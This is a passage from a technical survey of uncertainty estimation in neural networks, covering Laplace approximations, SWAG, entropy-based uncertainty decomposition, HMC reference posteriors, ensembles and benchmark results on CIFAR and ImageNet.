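The differences are all below 0.01, and every score is much closer to chance than to perfect separation. Detection improved as the corruptions got stronger. The new outputs also did better than the best softmax version of each method on this task, but the two were about equal on CIFAR-10.

#### How much comes from the training

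The comparison with softmax models mixes the effect of the new formulas with the effect of different training. A sigmoid or normal CDF model learns from the binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$-\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big(y_c \log\varphi(z_c) + (1 - y_c)\log\big(1 - \varphi(z_c)\big)\Big)$$

This loss pushes the correct output towards 1 and the others towards 0, which should keep the sum of the outputs close to 1 and make the closed form more accurate. It also changes the network. Without a Gaussian over the logits, the ImageNet ResNet-50 had an NLL of 0.915 with sigmoid outputs, 0.935 with normal CDF outputs and 0.937 with a softmax, so at least some of the sigmoid's advantage comes from the loss.

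The sigmoid isn't consistently better, either. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than the softmax with both Laplace and SNGP, and only the normal CDF improved on the softmax with all three methods:

| CIFAR-100 NLL | Softmax | Sigmoid | Normal CDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.922 | 0.942 | 0.888 |
| HET | 0.985 | 0.953 | 0.946 |
| SNGP | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

Because it needs different training, the method is also no longer post-hoc. One can't simply apply sigmoids to the logits of a softmax network, because the normalised sigmoid outputs depend on the average logit, which softmax training leaves undetermined apart from weight decay. Mucsányi and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained with a softmax and trained every combination of method and output function for another 50 epochs on ImageNet. Someone training a classifier from scratch could adopt the new outputs with little extra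 effort. For an existing softmax network, it is safer to sample from the logit Gaussian, or to use the mean-field formula with covariances if sampling is too slow.

#### Lost correlations between classes

The closed-form mean uses the variances of the logits but not their covariances, so the number of operations grows only linearly with the number of classes. However, positive correlations between logits make the sum of the outputs vary more, which makes the approximation worse.

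A Dirichlet also forces the probabilities of any two classes to have a negative covariance, $-\alpha_i\alpha_j / \big(\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0 + 1)\big)$. If a network is unsure whether a photograph shows a pet or a vehicle, and the sampled weights that favour "cat" also favour "dog", the two probabilities rise and fall together. A logistic-normal distribution can represent this, but under a Dirichlet with the same mean, one probability tends to fall when the other rises. Mucsányi and colleagues name this loss of correlations as a limitation of their method and leave more flexible distributions to future work.

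## What the spread of class probabilities says, near the data and far from it

The predictive distribution keeps only the mean of the class probabilities. Two sampled networks can average to (0.5, 0.5) on one photograph because both give those probabilities, and on another because one gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). The first photograph may be too blurred for anyone to classify, whereas an expert might be able to classify the second.

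### Predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

It is zero when one class has a probability of 1, and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If $p$ is the vector of class probabilities from one weight setting and $\bar p$ is the mean over the weight posterior, then

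$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The mutual information $I$ is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from the label. It equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of $p$ from $\bar p$, so it is zero only if all weight settings give the same probabilities.

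| | Both networks give (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.637 |

Researchers usually measure aleatoric uncertainty by the expected entropy and epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes this decomposition as standard in OOD detection and in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which inputs people should label next.

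With SWAG, each sampled network gives one vector of class probabilities. The entropy of the average vector is the predictive entropy, the average of the vectors' entropies is the expected entropy, and the mutual information is the first minus the second. Sampling few networks makes the mutual information too low, because the vectors lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. When the vectors' spread is small, the shortfall with $S$ networks is about $1/S$ of the true value, or roughly 3% for 30 networks and 10% for 10.

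For Gaussian logits, one draws logit vectors, applies the softmax and proceeds in the same way. The probit and mean-field formulas give only $\bar p$, and therefore only the predictive entropy. A Dirichlet needs no draws, since its expected entropy has a closed form:

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p)] = \psi(\alpha_0 + 1) - \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\,\psi(\alpha_c + 1)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The Dirichlet fitted earlier to the sigmoid example, with parameters 4.10, 0.73 and 0.34, has a predictive entropy of 0.64, an expected entropy of 0.50 and a mutual information of 0.14.

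### Why confidence levels off far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up an input to a ReLU network eventually pushes the softmax confidence towards 1. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this in two-class networks.

When the scaling factor $\delta$ is large, the logit grows in proportion to it. The derivatives of the logit with respect to the weights also grow at most in proportion to $\delta$. The standard deviation of the linearised logit is built from those derivatives, so it grows at the same rate as the mean. In the probit formula, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible and the factors of $\delta$ cancel:

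$$\frac{\delta m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\delta^2 v}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{m}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,v}}$$

The one-weight example has $m = 0.897$ and $v = 0.327$, so the right-hand side is 2.50 and the confidence tends to 0.924, while the MAP probability tends to 1. Averaging exactly instead of using the probit formula gives a limit of 0.942. This limit is the posterior probability that the weight is positive, because for very large inputs every weight setting gives a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1.

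| Input | MAP probability | Mean probability | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ (training data) | 0.710 | 0.698 | 0.613 | 0.582 | 0.031 |
| $x = 5$ | 0.989 | 0.908 | 0.306 | 0.164 | 0.142 |
| $x = 20$ | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.229 | 0.034 | 0.195 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.942 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |

The mutual information rises with distance from the data, as one would hope, but the predictive entropy falls. A system that flagged inputs with high predictive entropy would be more likely to flag $x = 1$, where all ten training observations are, than $x = 20$. The expected entropy falls to zero, although the data contain no evidence that labels at large inputs are noise-free.

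### How high the limit can be

The theorem requires a two-class ReLU network, linearised predictions and the probit formula. The Gaussian must also have positive variance in every direction. It can cover all the weights, provided there are at least as many weights as input dimensions, or only the final layer. For a last-layer Gaussian with mean $\mu$, the limit satisfies

$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

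where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance in the narrowest direction. With one weight, the bound equals the limit of 0.924. With many weights it can be useless. If $\|\mu\|$ is 2 and the smallest variance is 0.04, the bound is about 0.9999999. The true limit may be much lower, because it depends on the variance along the direction of the input's features, but the theorem guarantees only that it is below 1.

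Widening the prior lowers confidence far from the data, as Kristiadi and colleagues also prove, but only up to a point. If the one-weight model keeps its trained weight and its prior precision goes to zero, the variance rises to $1/2.06 = 0.485$ and the limiting confidence falls from 0.924 to 0.886. No prior precision can bring it lower. Widening the prior also reduces confidence on ordinary inputs.

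The theorem does not cover SWAG's usual predictions, which average the softmax outputs of sampled networks. As an input moves far from the data, each sampled ReLU network's probability for some class tends to 1, so the average probability of each class tends to the share of networks that predict it. If all 30 networks predict the same class, the confidence tends to 1.

In experiments on two-class problems, last-layer Laplace lowered confidence far from the training data. In a test with two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, mean confidence on random-noise images multiplied by 100 was 98.9% for the MAP estimate and 50.6% for last-layer Laplace. However, Kristiadi and colleagues had chosen the prior variance partly by rewarding low confidence on noise images, so this test resembled the tuning data. Mean confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

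The results with more classes, which the theorem doesn't cover, were mixed. When the input was noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer Laplace gave a mean confidence of 17.4% for a CIFAR-10 network but 99.9% for an MNIST network, both with ten classes. A KFAC Gaussian over all the layers reduced the MNIST network's mean confidence to 55.6%.

### Whether the spread measures ignorance

The spread depends on modelling choices as well as the data. When two-class logits have a small variance $v$, the mutual information is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\bar p(1 - \bar p)v$, so doubling the variance roughly doubles the mutual information. Halving the prior precision has this effect in the free directions of a Laplace posterior, as does doubling a small learning rate in SWAG. Even with the same Gaussian over the weights, sampled and linearised predictions can have very different spreads.

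Test labels can't easily show which spread is right. NLL, ECE and accuracy depend only on the mean, so they give the same scores to the two photographs in the opening example, whatever their labels are. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) cites a related proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss does not favour faithful estimates of a model's second-order uncertainty. With one label per image, there is no ground-truth second-order distribution to compare against.

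A Bayesian can answer that the second-order distribution doesn't have to match anything in the images, because it describes what someone should believe given a prior and the data. That justifies the exact posterior, but a Gaussian whose width comes from tuning needs other evidence, which joint predictions could provide. If two people independently labelled the same photograph, the agreeing networks would predict matching labels half the time, while the disagreeing ones would predict a match 98% of the time. Ordinary benchmarks don't test these joint predictions.

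#### Uncertainty that more of the same data can't remove

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Young proves that measuring it by mutual information can contradict this definition. In the proof, every training input is $x = 0$, where labels are fair coin flips. At $x = 1$ the label is always the same, but it is set by a hidden bit that has no effect at $x = 0$. The mutual information at $x = 1$ therefore stays at $\log 2$, or 0.693, however many examples are added at $x = 0$, though a single label at $x = 1$ would reduce it to zero.

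Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "more data" can come from anywhere, including $x = 1$, but objects that practitioners usually mean more data from the same source. The house-number photographs are a realistic version of this case. Collecting more CIFAR-10 images would do little to determine the weights that matter only for house numbers, so the Laplace posterior would keep the prior variance for those weights. The uncertainty is still epistemic in the sense that someone who knew the answer wouldn't have it, but it doesn't reliably indicate that a larger training set of the same kind would help.

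Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, describes the opposite situation, in which the data completely determine the function but not the weights. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. A network with more units than it needs can also split one unit's contribution among several in infinitely many ways. The posterior over the weights therefore stays spread out even with unlimited data, while the variance of the outputs falls to zero.

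Rügamer counts this remaining spread as epistemic uncertainty and proposes measuring it with the variance of the weights. That measure has little use for predicting classes, because the extra variance doesn't affect any prediction. For the same reason, a wide Gaussian over the weights isn't evidence of uncertain predictions.

### Objections to the entropy decomposition

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that mutual information lacks several properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. Their main example is a two-class problem in which every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. They take this uniform distribution to represent complete ignorance, so they expect epistemic uncertainty to be at its maximum. But the mutual information is only 0.193, and the expected entropy is 0.5. Mutual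 information reaches its maximum of 0.693 when half of the weight settings give one class probability 1 and the other half give the other class probability 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

They also object, correctly, that mutual information changes when the distribution moves without changing its width, but the effect in their example is small. By direct calculation, the mutual information is 0.027 for probabilities spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 and 0.030 for those spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, a smaller gap than they report.

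They also appear to be wrong that mutual information can fail to rise when probabilities spread further around the same mean, a claim that *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats. Such a spread always lowers the expected entropy, because entropy is strictly concave. The predictive entropy stays the same, because it depends only on the mean, so their difference, the mutual information, must rise.

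*An Isotropic Approach* uses variances instead of entropies, with a separate decomposition for each class:

$$\bar p_c(1 - \bar p_c) = \mathbb{E}[p_c(1 - p_c)] + \mathrm{Var}(p_c)$$

The variance term doesn't change when a distribution moves without changing its width. But it still has the problem of being lower for the uniform distribution (0.083) than for an even split between certainty in each class (0.25).

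Other papers defend mutual information while accepting that it has drawbacks. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) cites its conceptual foundation and its record in practice. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) argues that it detects disagreements that variance misses. In regression, two hypotheses can predict the same average value but differ in whether the outcomes form one cluster or two. This argument is weaker in classification, because the class probabilities describe the label's whole distribution, so any disagreement produces variance in the probability of at least one class.

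A deeper objection is to adding the two parts together. A learner with no data should arguably have the highest possible total uncertainty and the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. These maximums are equal here, so aleatoric uncertainty would have to be zero, even if the labels are noisy. Wimmer and colleagues also point out that the expected entropy is only an estimate of the noise in the labels, and that it depends on what the learner doesn't yet know.

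*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) accepts much of this and treats both terms as estimates. The mutual information estimates how far the predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data. In the one-weight example at $x = 1$, the mutual information is 0.031 and the predictive entropy is 0.613. If the true frequency of positive labels is 0.8, the entropy will eventually fall to 0.500, a drop more than three times as large as estimated. If the true frequency is 0.6, the entropy will rise to 0.673. The estimate is the average of such changes over the posterior, so it can be far from the actual change.

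In active learning, choosing inputs by mutual information worked better than choosing them by predictive entropy, even where predictive entropy was the better estimate of the long-run change. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* suggests this is because mutual information is better at estimating how much the next label will reveal about the weights. In small test models where exact calculation was possible, mutual information tracked this more closely than it tracked the long-run change. This supports using it to choose which inputs to label, but doesn't make it a general measure of ignorance. The paper recommends starting from the decision to be made and measuring uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available action.

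### Testing whether the two parts separate

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared the expected entropy and the mutual information for twelve methods, including last-layer Laplace and SWAG. The two should often rank images differently if they measure different things, but their rank correlation was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. *Position* (2025) reports a similar overlap in practical tasks. Aleatoric and epistemic estimates were about equally good at detecting OOD inputs, and also at predicting disagreement among human annotators.

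Some of the correlation comes from turning logits into probabilities. Suppose two images both have a logit variance of 0.1, but one has a mean probability of 0.5 and the other 0.99. By the approximation above, the mutual information is about 0.0125 for the first and 0.0005 for the second. The first image also has a much higher expected entropy, so the two measures rise together even though the logit variance is the same.

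De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that a correlation between estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't prove a failure to separate them. If ambiguous images are also rare in the training set, accurate estimates should be correlated. The ImageNet benchmark does find that ambiguous images are underrepresented, but it puts the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. That figure relies on the models' own epistemic estimates, so it isn't conclusive. More convincingly, the benchmark found a correlation of only 0.15 between the softmax entropy of an ordinary network and a measure of distance from the training images in feature space.

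De Jong and colleagues tried to change one kind of uncertainty at a time. Training on less data should increase only epistemic uncertainty, and randomly changing labels should increase only aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information mostly behaved as expected, falling as the training set grew and staying fairly steady as label noise increased. The expected entropy rose with more training data when it should have stayed constant. A set of independently trained ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. None of the four methods in their main experiments was Laplace or SWAG.

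Wimmer and colleagues tested a Laplace approximation with ten draws. On MNIST, its mutual information fell as the training set grew, and the approximation matched their expectations better than a set of independently trained networks did. In another test, classifiers were trained to separate tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested on nearly square shapes. Wimmer and colleagues expected mainly aleatoric uncertainty, since the shapes lay between the classes, but with the Laplace approximation most of the measured increase was epistemic.

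That may have been the right answer. The training rectangles were well separated and included no nearly square shapes, so the networks could reasonably place the boundary differently. For irregular polygons, which belonged to neither class, Laplace again increased almost only the epistemic part, this time as expected.

If an application needs the two parts of the uncertainty to behave differently, estimating them separately may be better. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one set of weights to predict reducible errors and another to predict lasting ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five datasets without worsening the predictions, but it requires a specially designed network. *JUCAL* keeps the usual division between disagreement among networks and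 uncertainty within each one, and calibrates the two separately.

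## What a single Gaussian leaves out of the posterior

The Laplace approximation and SWAG both describe the weights around one trained solution. The posterior of a deep network also covers very different solutions, which can form separate peaks. Even near the trained weights, the posterior may not look Gaussian, because it can be lopsided or its high-probability weights can lie along a curve.

### Missing peaks, skewness and curves

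Leaving out a peak of the posterior matters only if its networks predict something different from the networks the Gaussian covers. Most of the missing peaks contain the same networks with their hidden units reordered, which doesn't change the predictions. A layer with 512 units has more than $10^{1000}$ orderings.

Suppose a one-weight classifier gives the positive label the probability $\sigma(5\sin(wx))$, and all the training inputs are whole numbers. The weights 1.57 and 7.85 differ by $2\pi$, so they give identical probabilities on every training input. But at $x = 0.5$, the first gives 0.97 and the second 0.03. A narrow Gaussian around 1.57 would predict about 0.97, while averaging equally over both peaks of the posterior gives 0.5.

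Skewness can cause errors even when the posterior has only one peak. In the earlier one-weight model with ten observations at $x = 1$, suppose all ten labels are positive and the prior variance is 100. The loss rises steeply for negative weights, which misclassify every observation, and very slowly for large positive ones. The posterior peaks at about 5.2, but its mean is about 9.8. The Laplace Gaussian has a standard deviation of 4.0 around the peak, so it puts about 10% of its mass on negative weights, where the true posterior has about 0.002%. This makes the model underconfident on its own training data, since the average probability of the positive label at $x = 1$ is about 0.88 under the Laplace Gaussian and 0.99 under the true posterior.

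When weights that give the same function lie on a curve, both averaging them and sampling along a straight line can change the function. In the two-weight model $f(x) = acx$, every pair with $ac = 1$ gives the same function, with a slope of 1. If SWAG saved the checkpoints $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$, their mean would be $(1.25, 1.25)$, which has a slope of 1.56. In practice SWA solutions predict well, presumably because SGD covers only a short stretch of any such curve. A Laplace Gaussian can extend much further, which is one reason that sampling from it underfits.

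### What long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs found

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) studied real posteriors by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) at a scale impractical for applications. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over the loss surface. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path for many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the error introduced by the step size. Given unlimited time, the accepted points are samples from the exact posterior.

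Their main network was a ResNet-20 trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a gradient over the whole training set. They ran three independent chains on 512 Google TPU chips and kept 240 samples from each chain. The total computation equalled more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

The chains' predictions matched much more closely than their weights. A standard diagnostic compares the variance of the pooled chains with the variance within each chain, and a ratio near 1 means a single chain has covered the same range as all of them. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images. For some weights it was very large, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space.

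Izmailov and colleagues found that the posterior was far from Gaussian. They plotted its density over the plane through three samples from the same Markov chain, and the samples sat on three peaks that looked isolated. Routes of high density outside the plane probably connect these peaks, because a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated ones. This suggests that some solutions that seem separate belong to one large, winding region, most of which a single Gaussian would still miss.

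They also compared the HMC predictions with those of methods that need less compute. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so a lower value means the method is closer to HMC.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
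|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 | 70.91% |
| One ordinary network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 | 71.04% |
| One Gaussian with independent weights | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 | 75.40% |
| 50 independently trained networks | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 | 76.99% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical learning rate | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 | 76.43% |

The Gaussian in the table comes from variational inference, which fits the mean and variance of each weight by optimisation. It was closer to HMC than a single network was, but not as close as 50 separate networks. The comparison did not include Laplace or SWAG, and its result may not apply to them because both can represent correlations between weights. The only direct comparison of SWAG with HMC used five small regression datasets and networks with 50 hidden units, and HMC generally had the higher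 test likelihood.

Wenzel and colleagues had found that the standard, untempered posterior predicted worse than ordinary training, but in these runs it predicted better. On a dataset of film reviews, it also had higher accuracy and likelihood than at any other temperature tested. Izmailov and colleagues traced the earlier result largely to data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images), which they had switched off in their own runs.

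#### How far HMC can serve as a reference

No test can prove that a chain has converged, because the chain may have missed a region that holds most of the posterior probability. These chains disagreed over the weights, which shows that they hadn't explored the whole posterior. Two HMC estimates agreed with each other on only 94% of test images, so a method that agrees with HMC on 92% is only two points below the practical limit.

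The network also used smooth activations instead of ReLU, and a substitute for batch normalisation, partly so that the posterior would be well defined. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the posteriors of standard image classifiers, which are usually trained with augmentation.

More fundamentally, matching the posterior doesn't guarantee good predictions. On corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, HMC was about as accurate as a single ordinary network and worse than every other method in the table. Closeness to HMC is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for such images. Comparing a method with HMC is a better test of whether it approximates Bayes' rule than of whether it is useful.

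### Deep ensembles and MultiSWAG

The simplest way to cover several peaks is with a deep ensemble, which averages the class probabilities of several copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights. Wilson and Izmailov argue that this approximates the same predictive integral as Bayesian methods, although many papers treat it as an alternative to them. A second sample from the same region adds little to the average because it gives nearly the same function, while a network from another region can add a lot.

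In a test on a small regression problem, 200 HMC chains gave a close approximation to the true predictive distribution. Adding networks to a deep ensemble quickly brought its predictions closer to this reference. Drawing more samples from a single variational Gaussian hardly helped, and its predictions stayed overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data.

A deep ensemble still treats each solution as a single point. MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov introduced in 2020, runs SWAG on each of the $K$ networks. If fit number $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, the result is the equal-weight mixture of Gaussians given in *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022):

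$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(\mu_1, \Sigma_1) + \dots + \mathcal{N}(\mu_K, \Sigma_K)}{K}$$

Training three SWAG fits takes about as long as training an ordinary ensemble of three networks. Prediction takes longer, because drawing 20 samples from each Gaussian means running the network 60 times per image.

The original SWAG paper had already reported good results for the idea in a small comparison. Maddox and colleagues trained a PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 and measured the test NLL of four combinations. The last column converts each NLL into the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct class.

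| Model | NLL | Mean probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary networks | 0.6922 | 0.500 |
| One SWAG fit | 0.6595 | 0.517 |
| Five ordinary networks | 0.6478 | 0.523 |
| Three SWAG fits | 0.6178 | 0.539 |

One SWAG fit performed better than three ordinary networks combined and nearly as well as five, with a fifth of the training computation used for the five. The three ordinary networks were quite accurate, at 82.1%, so Maddox and colleagues attribute SWAG's advantage to better calibration. Combining three SWAG fits improved on a single SWAG fit by more than combining five ordinary networks did.

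This result covers one architecture on one dataset, and it doesn't separate the effect of the Gaussian from that of weight averaging. A comparison with an ensemble of three SWA solutions would have separated them. Wilson and Izmailov later tested such ensembles, which they called MultiSWA, on blurred CIFAR-10 images. MultiSWA had a lower NLL than ordinary ensembles for the same compute, so weight averaging explains part of the gain. MultiSWAG did clearly better than MultiSWA on heavily blurred images, which suggests that the covariance also helps.

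MultiSWAG also removed double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets wider. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels shuffled, a single SWAG fit still showed the pattern, while MultiSWAG improved steadily with width.

### Mixtures of Laplace approximations

The same idea works with Laplace and can be applied to an already trained ensemble. In *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021), Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues fitted last-layer Laplace to each network, computed its class probabilities with the extended probit, and averaged the probabilities across networks. In principle, each network should be weighted in proportion to its marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihoods were nearly equal for networks that differed only in their random initialization, so the researchers gave every network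 the same weight.

With five networks trained on CIFAR-10, the mixture was the best of six methods at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones:

| Method | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Prediction time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.917 | 0.900 | 1.2 s |
| One SWAG fit | 0.916 | 0.882 | 21.9 s |
| One last-layer Laplace fit | 0.936 | 0.908 | 1.1 s |
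| Five ordinary networks | 0.954 | 0.913 | 3.8 s |
| Five SWAG fits | 0.956 | 0.911 | 114.5 s |
| Five last-layer Laplace fits | 0.962 | 0.920 | 4.0 s |

Every method with five networks beat every method with one, but on corrupted CIFAR-10 images a single last-layer Laplace fit had a higher likelihood than the deep ensemble. Eschenhagen and colleagues conclude that covering several peaks isn't the only reason ensembles do well. The Laplace methods had a small advantage because their prior precision was tuned on images from the test set.

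Adding local uncertainty to an ensemble can also worsen its calibration. On ImageNet photographs with mild corruptions, the plain ensemble was better calibrated than the mixture. The ensemble was probably well calibrated already, so adding uncertainty around each network made the predictions underconfident.

The mixture also limits confidence far from the data, which an ordinary ensemble of ReLU networks isn't guaranteed to do. Eschenhagen and colleagues generalized the earlier two-class theorem to any number of classes, for networks without biases and with the extended probit. A mixture's upper limit on confidence is the average of its components' limits.

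### Following the curve

Adding more Gaussians doesn't let any one of them follow a curved region of the posterior. The Laplace diffusion described earlier can follow a curve, and so can Bergamin and colleagues' Riemannian Laplace, which measures distance in a way that depends on the loss surface.

*Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, December 2025) proposes a simpler method that needs no second derivatives. It makes many copies of the trained weights and gives each a fixed random direction. It then repeatedly moves each copy a small step in its direction and runs a few steps of gradient descent to bring the loss back down.

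In the $acx$ model, a copy might start at $(1, 1)$ and step to $(1.5, 0.5)$, where the product $ac$ is 0.75. If the loss depends only on $ac$, gradient descent in very small steps would bring the copy to about $(1.55, 0.64)$, where the product is 1 again. The next step starts from there, so the path follows the curve $ac = 1$.

These paths are the training data for an autoencoder, a network that compresses each set of weights into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Its training objective spaces successive points on a path evenly and pushes other pairs apart, which should straighten the paths. To draw a new network, one picks a path at random, then a random point on the straight line between its compressed ends, and decodes that point into weights.

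| NLL | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, sampled | 2.42 | 2.24 | 2.29 |
| Laplace, linearised | 0.96 | 1.27 | 1.93 |
| Riemannian Laplace, linearised | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| SWAG | 0.24 | 0.89 | 1.97 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.17 | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Path method | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The path method had the lowest NLL of these on two of the three datasets, but the baselines were very weak. On MNIST, sampled Laplace did worse than giving all ten classes equal probability, which would produce an NLL of 2.30. Reichlin and colleagues acknowledge that their Laplace scores are worse than in other studies and point to differences in network size and training. The CIFAR-10 test also varied only the last two layers of a ResNet-18. In that test, the path method was less well calibrated than SWAG, with an ECE of 9.3% compared with 3.5%.

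The method also has a theoretical gap, because it spreads its draws evenly along each path regardless of the posterior density and ends each path after a chosen number of steps. Its uncertainty therefore depends on the step size and path length, much as SWAG's depends on the learning rate. Because every path starts from the same trained weights, the method can follow a curved region of the posterior but is unlikely to reach a separate peak.

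### Whether one solution is enough

Daxberger and colleagues write that using a single peak may be less limiting in practice than one might think, since last-layer Laplace was competitive with deep ensembles on calibration, including on corrupted images. Maddox and colleagues give a geometric reason for optimism. They found that the posterior is close to Gaussian within one region, at least in the few directions that SGD explores.

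The case for a single Gaussian is weakest for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In Daxberger and colleagues' own tests with CIFAR-10 networks, the average AUROC was 0.940 for a deep ensemble, 0.922 for default last-layer Laplace and 0.921 for a single ordinary network. Using several networks had the same advantage in the later mixture experiments.

The HMC runs appear to support the claim, since two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one for the same amount of computation. But a single chain moved through a large, irregular region and found networks that disagreed strongly. On some test images, the probability of the correct class alternated between near 1 and near 0 along the chain. One connected region may well contain enough variety for good predictions, but a Gaussian around one point in it covers much less of that variety.

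## Measured accuracy, calibration and cost

Published benchmarks disagree about whether the Laplace approximation or SWAG gives better class probabilities. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers differ in which weights the Gaussian covers, where they centre it, how they make predictions from it and how they tune its width. The best-known comparisons date from 2019 and 2021. Those from 2026 use text, medical records, recordings from unfamiliar laboratories and very small training sets.

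### SWAG's lead in the 2019 experiments

Maddox and colleagues trained three image classifiers (VGG-16, PreResNet-164 and WideResNet-28x10) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each. For both SWAG and Laplace, they averaged the predictions of 30 sampled networks. These are the CIFAR-100 results:

| Method | NLL, VGG-16 | NLL, PreResNet | NLL, WideResNet | ECE, VGG-16 | ECE, PreResNet | ECE, WideResNet |
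|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 1.731 | 0.947 | 0.796 | 0.1870 | 0.1012 | 0.0479 |
| KFAC Laplace | 1.192 | 0.788 | 0.769 | 0.0778 | 0.0158 | 0.0379 |
| SWA | 1.278 | 0.737 | 0.668 | 0.1514 | 0.0700 | 0.0684 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 1.039 | 0.677 | 0.613 | 0.0291 | 0.0175 | 0.0220 |
| SWAG | 0.948 | 0.660 | 0.608 | 0.0395 | 0.0587 | 0.0113 |

SWAG had the lowest NLL of the five methods for every network, but its calibration was less consistent. Its ECE was 0.0113 on the WideResNet, against 0.0379 for Laplace, but 0.0587 on the PreResNet-164, against 0.0158 for Laplace. Across both datasets, SWAG and Laplace each had the lower ECE in three of the six tests. SWAG with only the diagonal part of its covariance had an ECE of 0.0239 on the PreResNet-164, well below that of full SWAG. One possible explanation is that the full covariance was wide enough to make the network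 underconfident.

Part of SWAG's lead over Laplace in NLL probably comes from its Gaussian being centred on better weights. On the PreResNet-164, accuracy was 78.50% for ordinary SGD and 78.51% for Laplace, compared with 80.19% for SWA and 79.90% for SWAG. The Laplace Gaussian was therefore almost certainly centred on the SGD weights, which were less accurate than the SWA average at the centre of SWAG's Gaussian.

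In five of the six tests, Laplace lowered the NLL of its centre, the SGD solution, by a larger percentage than SWAG lowered the NLL of its own centre, the SWA solution. The exception was the WideResNet on CIFAR-100. On the PreResNet-164, the reductions were 17% for Laplace and 11% for SWAG. This comparison somewhat favours Laplace, because a poorly calibrated starting point leaves more room for improvement. Fitting a Laplace approximation at the SWA solution would have been a fairer test of the two covariances.

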